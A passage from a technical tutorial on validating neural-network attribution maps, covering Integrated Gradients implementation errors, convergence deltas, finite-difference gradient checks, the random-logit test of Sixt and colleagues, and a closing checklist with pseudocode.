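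The tutorial's code has two other faults. It never clears the gradients stored for the input, so each step's gradient is added to the earlier ones. It also differentiates with respect to the original input instead of the point on the path, which multiplies each gradient by α. For a linear model and the tutorial's 20 steps, the scores are 0.05 + 0.10 + … + 1 = 10.5 times too large. Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in the target would reveal this error.

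### The negative class of a single-output model

A binary classifier with a single sigmoid output p has no separate output to select for the negative class. The probability of that class is 1 − p, so its gradient is −∇p and every attribution score changes sign. If p falls from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.1 at the input, the Integrated Gradients scores add up to −0.4 for the positive class and +0.4 for the negative class.

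In the PyTorch forum thread *Integrated gradients for negative labeled examples*, a Captum user asks how to explain negative predictions from a model with a single sigmoid output. One suggestion is to replace the sigmoid with a two-class softmax. The user proposes returning 1 − sigmoid(z) instead, which works without retraining. Another reply says to read positive scores as evidence for the positive class and negative scores as evidence against it. That also works, except with methods that discard negative values, such as Grad-CAM. Those methods require negating the output before computing the map.

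Seldon's library reverses the gradient when the user selects class 0 of a single-output model, and logs a warning if the user selects no class. But the published code appears to apply the opposite sign when it computes the convergence delta. If p rises by 0.4 and the attributions for the positive class are exact, the delta would be 0.8 instead of 0. Users of these models should calculate the delta themselves.

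### The convergence delta

A convergence delta is informative mainly as a fraction of the total that the attributions must sum to under completeness. The cat logit rises by 4, so a delta of 0.01 is 0.25% of the total. If the target is instead a probability that rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the same delta is 20% of the total.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the required change. A relative error of 5% is a reasonable limit, but a saturated target can need more steps than a user expects. With 20 steps, each using the gradient at its far end, the scores for the probability of cat add up to 1.3% less than they should. Multiplying all the model's weights by 10 increases the shortfall to 17%, because nearly all of the rise in probability then happens in the first few steps. For the logit, one step is enough with either set of weights, because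 the logits are linear.

When positive and negative scores cancel and leave a total close to zero, a relative limit is impossible to meet. The user can then compare the delta with the sum of the absolute scores, and double the number of steps to see whether the map changes.

### Finite differences

Point-gradient methods have no convergence delta. The user can instead check their gradients with finite differences, as in the earlier example that changed whiskers by 0.01. JAX's *Automatic differentiation* shows how to test many features together, with a random direction v of length 1 and a small step ε:

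(S(x + εv/2) − S(x − εv/2)) / ε ≈ v · ∇S(x)

JAX's example uses a small classifier's weights as x and its loss as S. The left side is 1.3041 and the right side is 1.3007, a difference of about 0.3%.

In a large image, a single pixel has almost no weight in a random direction, so an error confined to a few pixels could go undetected. The highest-scoring feature is worth testing separately. For text, the change applies to the token's embedding.

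PyTorch's *torch.autograd.gradcheck.gradcheck* compares the computed gradient with a finite-difference estimate. Its defaults, meant for double precision, are a step of 10⁻⁶ and an allowed difference of 10⁻⁵ plus 0.1% of the gradient. In the forum thread *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?*, the advice for single precision is a step of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴, although the user who asked got the test to pass only with 10⁻². A correct gradient can also fail where the function has a corner, as a ReLU does at zero.

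The fixed allowance of 10⁻⁵ is too large for a saturated probability. In the three-class model with weights multiplied by 20, the whiskers gradient is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient with the wrong sign would pass the test. Testing the log-odds avoids this, because their gradient is about 20.

The convergence delta and finite differences only check the calculation for the selected class, so neither can detect that the class is wrong. If the user selects "dog" by mistake, the scores for the original model are (3, 0, 0), the dog logit rises by exactly 3, and small changes to the input change that logit as the gradient predicts.

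### Changing the target

If a map explains a particular class, selecting another class should usually change it. When the two maps are identical, the program may not be using the user's selection. The attribution method itself can also cause this, as *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed with its random-logit test.

They used the same method to explain the logit of an image's correct class and a randomly chosen logit, then compared the two maps using SSIM, an index of image similarity that equals 1 when the images are identical. They used a small CIFAR-10 network and two ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 validation images.

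Several methods scored close to 1, so their maps hardly depended on the class. The others scored roughly 0.4 to 0.8. In one example on VGG-16, the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes only positive contributions produced maps that looked the same for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel".

#### Why some maps ignore the class

A two-neuron example shows the cause. Suppose each neuron in a layer passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other one. One class starts with all its relevance on the left and another with all of it on the right:

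| Layers passed | First class (left, right) | Second class (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.5008, 0.4992 | 0.4992, 0.5008 |

After four layers, the two classes are almost indistinguishable. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix sends every starting vector onto the same line, so the choice of class can change only the scale or sign of the map. Negative entries can prevent this. With shares of 1.5 and −0.5 in place of 0.6 and 0.4, the gap between the two classes doubles at every layer.

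The methods they studied fall into these groups:

| Method | Does the map depend on the later layers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with positive contributions only, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop | Hardly | Non-negative matrices, with a proof |
| LRP with positive contributions weighted 2 and negative ones 1 | Hardly | Measured convergence |
| PatternAttribution | Hardly | Measured convergence, without a general proof |
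| Guided backpropagation, Deconv, RectGrad | Hardly | An extra ReLU or threshold on the way back |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Positive and negative contributions mix |
| Gradient, gradient times input | Yes | The matrices keep their signs |

Sixt and colleagues confirmed the explanation for DeepLIFT by stopping its positive and negative contributions from mixing, after which its maps converged as well. Basic LRP belongs in the last row because it equals gradient times input in a ReLU network. A user therefore can't tell from the name "LRP" alone whether the map will depend on the class.

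The evaluation library Quantus has since adopted the random-logit test as one of its standard metrics.

#### Objections to such tests

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain the insensitivity differently. They argue that these methods filter out negative terms during the backward pass, which leaves a map that resembles the input. They prove that the map approximates the input image for a network with one hidden layer, random weights and many filters. They conclude that the maps show what input information the network uses, not how much each pixel contributes.

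Zheng and colleagues' account mainly concerns a related test, which replaces the network's weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. They also summarise Binder and colleagues' objection that randomising the weights from the last layer backwards tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so strongly activated regions still dominate the map. That objection doesn't apply to the random-logit test, which leaves the network unchanged. Even if Zheng and colleagues are right about what the maps show, a map that is the same for "cat" and "dog" can't explain why the network predicted one rather than the other.

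The random-logit test also has limits, because two classes that share evidence can correctly have similar maps. The cat and dog logit maps, (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0), have a cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite direction. The log-odds maps have a similarity of −0.87. A user who gets similar logit maps should try an unrelated class or a contrastive target before blaming the method.

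Taking absolute values makes the two probability maps of a two-class model look identical. In their separate weight-randomisation test, Sixt and colleagues compared each map with both the original map and its negative, because randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign. For contrastive targets, opposite explanations would count as the same under this comparison.

Low similarity between the maps for different classes proves little, since a method that returned random noise would also produce different maps. Sixt and colleagues report that LRP does not converge when its positive and negative weights are large enough, but its maps are then rather noisy.

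### Testing the map on its own target

The last check is to change the features that the map highlights and see whether the target responds. The measurement has to use the same number as the attribution. Setting one feature to zero at a time in the three-class model gives these falls:

| Feature set to 0 | Cat logit | Probability of cat | Log-odds of cat | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3 | 0.283 | 1.186 | 0 |
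| Whiskers | 1 | 0.237 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | −0.016 | −0.078 | 0 |

An attribution map of the cat logit ranks fur first. That ranking is right for the cat logit, but it looks like a failure when tested on the cat logit minus the dog logit, because removing the fur doesn't change that difference.

The right size of change also depends on the attribution method. A gradient predicts only the effect of small changes, so the user should test it by changing the features slightly. For Integrated Gradients, the user should replace the features with their baseline values. Replacing one feature may not change the output by exactly its score, because its effect can depend on the other features, but replacing all of them together must change the output by the sum of their scores.

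For generated text, the measurement should keep the answer fixed and score the same token at the same place in it.

A second measurement can reveal a badly chosen target. In the altered three-class model, where the background adds 5 to every logit, measuring only the cat logit would confirm the logit map. Measuring the probability as well would show that the map doesn't explain why the model answered "cat".

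A map derived from the probability should be expected to score best on a test that measures the probability, as Eriksson and colleagues objected, so matched measurements can't show which target is best. Comparing targets requires outside evidence, such as a planted trigger whose position the researcher knows.

### The whole procedure

In the pseudocode below, `S` returns the chosen output for a fixed class, `attribute` is any attribution method, and `gradient` is the plain gradient.

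```
put the model in inference mode
c = class or token to explain, chosen once at input x
S(x) = chosen output for c

check that S(x) has one number per example
print name of c, S(x), top classes and their scores

A = attribute(S, x, baseline)

if the method satisfies completeness:
    total = S(x) - S(baseline)
    check that |sum(A) - total| <= 0.05 * |total|

v = random direction of length 1
d = (S(x + e*v/2) - S(x - e*v/2)) / e
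check that d is close to dot(v, gradient(S, x))

B = attribute(same output for another class, x, baseline)
compare A with B, keeping the signs

x2 = x with its highest-scoring features replaced
compare S(x) - S(x2) with the effect of replacing random features
```

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Leftover classes or positions | A wrong index, or a sum made earlier in the code |
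| Name and score | A wrong class, token or kind of output | A class that changes along the path |
| Convergence delta | Too few steps, accumulated gradients, a changing class | A wrong class used throughout |
| Finite differences | A broken or incomplete gradient | A wrong class, and errors in very small gradients |
| Another class | An ignored selection, or a method that is insensitive to the class | A map that changes for the wrong reason |
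| Replaced features | A map that ranks irrelevant features highly | A correct map of an unsuitable target |
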